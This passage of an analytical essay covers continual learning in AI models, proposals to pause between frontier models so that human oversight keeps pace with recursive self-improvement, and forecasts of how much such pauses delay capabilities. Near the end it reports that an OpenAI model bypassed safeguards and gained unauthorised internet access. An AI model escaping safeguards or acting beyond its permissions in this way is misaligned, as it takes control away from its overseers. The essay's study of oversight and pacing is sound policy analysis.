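Companies' statements about continual learning are more ambitious than their products. At the end of 2025, as Wilf-Townsend describes, the products for general-purpose models were limited to memory features that carry facts about a user into new sessions and summaries that Claude wrote for itself during long sessions. Dots have since added agents that keep working between conversations, but that doesn't mean the agents keep learning. Comparing a Dot after a month of work with a new one would show how much the older one had learned.

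Anthropic's public statements have been the most optimistic. Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026 but gave no test for one, so either a much better notes file or a model that rewrites its own weights could count. The notes file would mainly raise the retention mark for deployed agents in the table, while the model would need its own row.

Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, according to Transformer. This doesn't show how close his company is to a solution. Google has published more of its work, including Titans and Nested Learning. But the Nested Learning model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the roboticist Chris Paxton thought it seemed far from useful on anything but toy tasks.

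David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, wants AI systems to learn more from experience. Dupoux and colleagues cite him and Richard Sutton for the concern that language models cannot learn beyond current human knowledge because they do not interact with an environment. The mathematics results of 2026 show that models can go well beyond human knowledge in at least one subject, but they don't refute this concern, because proof checkers and automatic scoring give a model something to interact with. Mathematics is unusual in how easily it can provide this.

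Researchers disagree about whether continual learning requires a new method. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects a major change in algorithms and thinks the field is three to five big papers away. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. If Lambert is right, the marks for agents with notes could rise gradually with each release, without any announcement that continual learning had been solved.

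Learning after release would also give users more control over what a model becomes. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through daily use. The agent has the most influence over this change but knows the least about how to prevent it. Laws that single out models by the computing power used to train them would become less reliable, because a model could gain dangerous abilities after training. Weak supervision could therefore become common even if every developer trained its models carefully.

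### Deliberate pauses between models

Developers have the most control over the outer process between one model and the next, since they decide when to start a training run. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Others in the industry had asked for something similar. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter calling for the tools to deliberately pace automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

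*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) turned the idea into proposals for legislation and some voluntary steps. It distinguishes ordinary uses of AI in research from "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. To keep companies away from the latter, Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve future ones.

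Anthropic is trying a shorter version. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at developing upcoming models. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that no incident prompted the delay and that it will last longer if safety and security are not good enough by January.

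Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

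The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much delay these measures would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic keeps applying the 14-day wait to every new model, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All these figures are medians of very wide distributions.

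Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the similar results are not independent confirmation. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two, which is much longer than 126 days.

The gains are small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose new models' usefulness for research grows smoothly and doubles every six months. A model that is 14 days behind is then about 5 percent less useful, and one 60 days behind is about 20 percent less useful. If usefulness doubled every month instead, the losses would be about 28 and 75 percent. A fixed wait therefore slows research more as the loop accelerates, which fits Amodei's description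 of it as a "control rod". The company also gives up more by waiting just when the wait is most needed.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether a company follows such a rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety research. The article also notes that Anthropic's October filing for investors had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The earlier disclosure makes the November announcement less new, but it is some evidence that the delay is real, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. Evaluators who work inside the company could provide stronger evidence. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei wants the law to require them.

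OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September, because one of them had bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, Business Standard reports. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. New safeguards would be required before systems cross each threshold.

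Such pauses affect AI-run research more than the other setups. A company could wait 90 days between models while its customers' agents kept adding to their notes. To slow that learning, developers would have to limit or review what the agents store, which none of these waiting periods requires.

### Which combinations exist

Two pairs of conditions are already common. Deployed agents combine some retention with weak supervision, but they don't choose well what to keep. Reinforcement learning combines fast learning in context with reliable selection, but what the inner learner has learned is lost after every episode. AI-run research combines retention with partial selection and self-revision, but it is slow.

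No known system fully meets both the speed and retention conditions. Doc-to-LoRA comes close, but learning one document doesn't help it learn the next. No known system can reliably judge its own ideas across subjects, keep the good ones and build on them for months without correction, either. A deployed agent could do this if its judgment and note-taking improved, and AI-run research could do it if people stopped directing and reviewing the work.

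In mathematics, a company could already combine more of the conditions than any row of the table does. Suppose a fleet of agents shares a library that accepts only theorems whose proofs Lean has checked. This would keep out false results, and the agents would never have to rewrite old entries. Such rewriting damaged the memories in the experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues. The agents could choose what to prove next and work for months without a person. This setup would meet the selection and weak supervision conditions and partly meet self-revision. It would also meet retention if later proofs drew on earlier ones. The fleet might still only accumulate theorems, and it would meet the speed condition only if the library improved the agents much faster than new rounds of training could.
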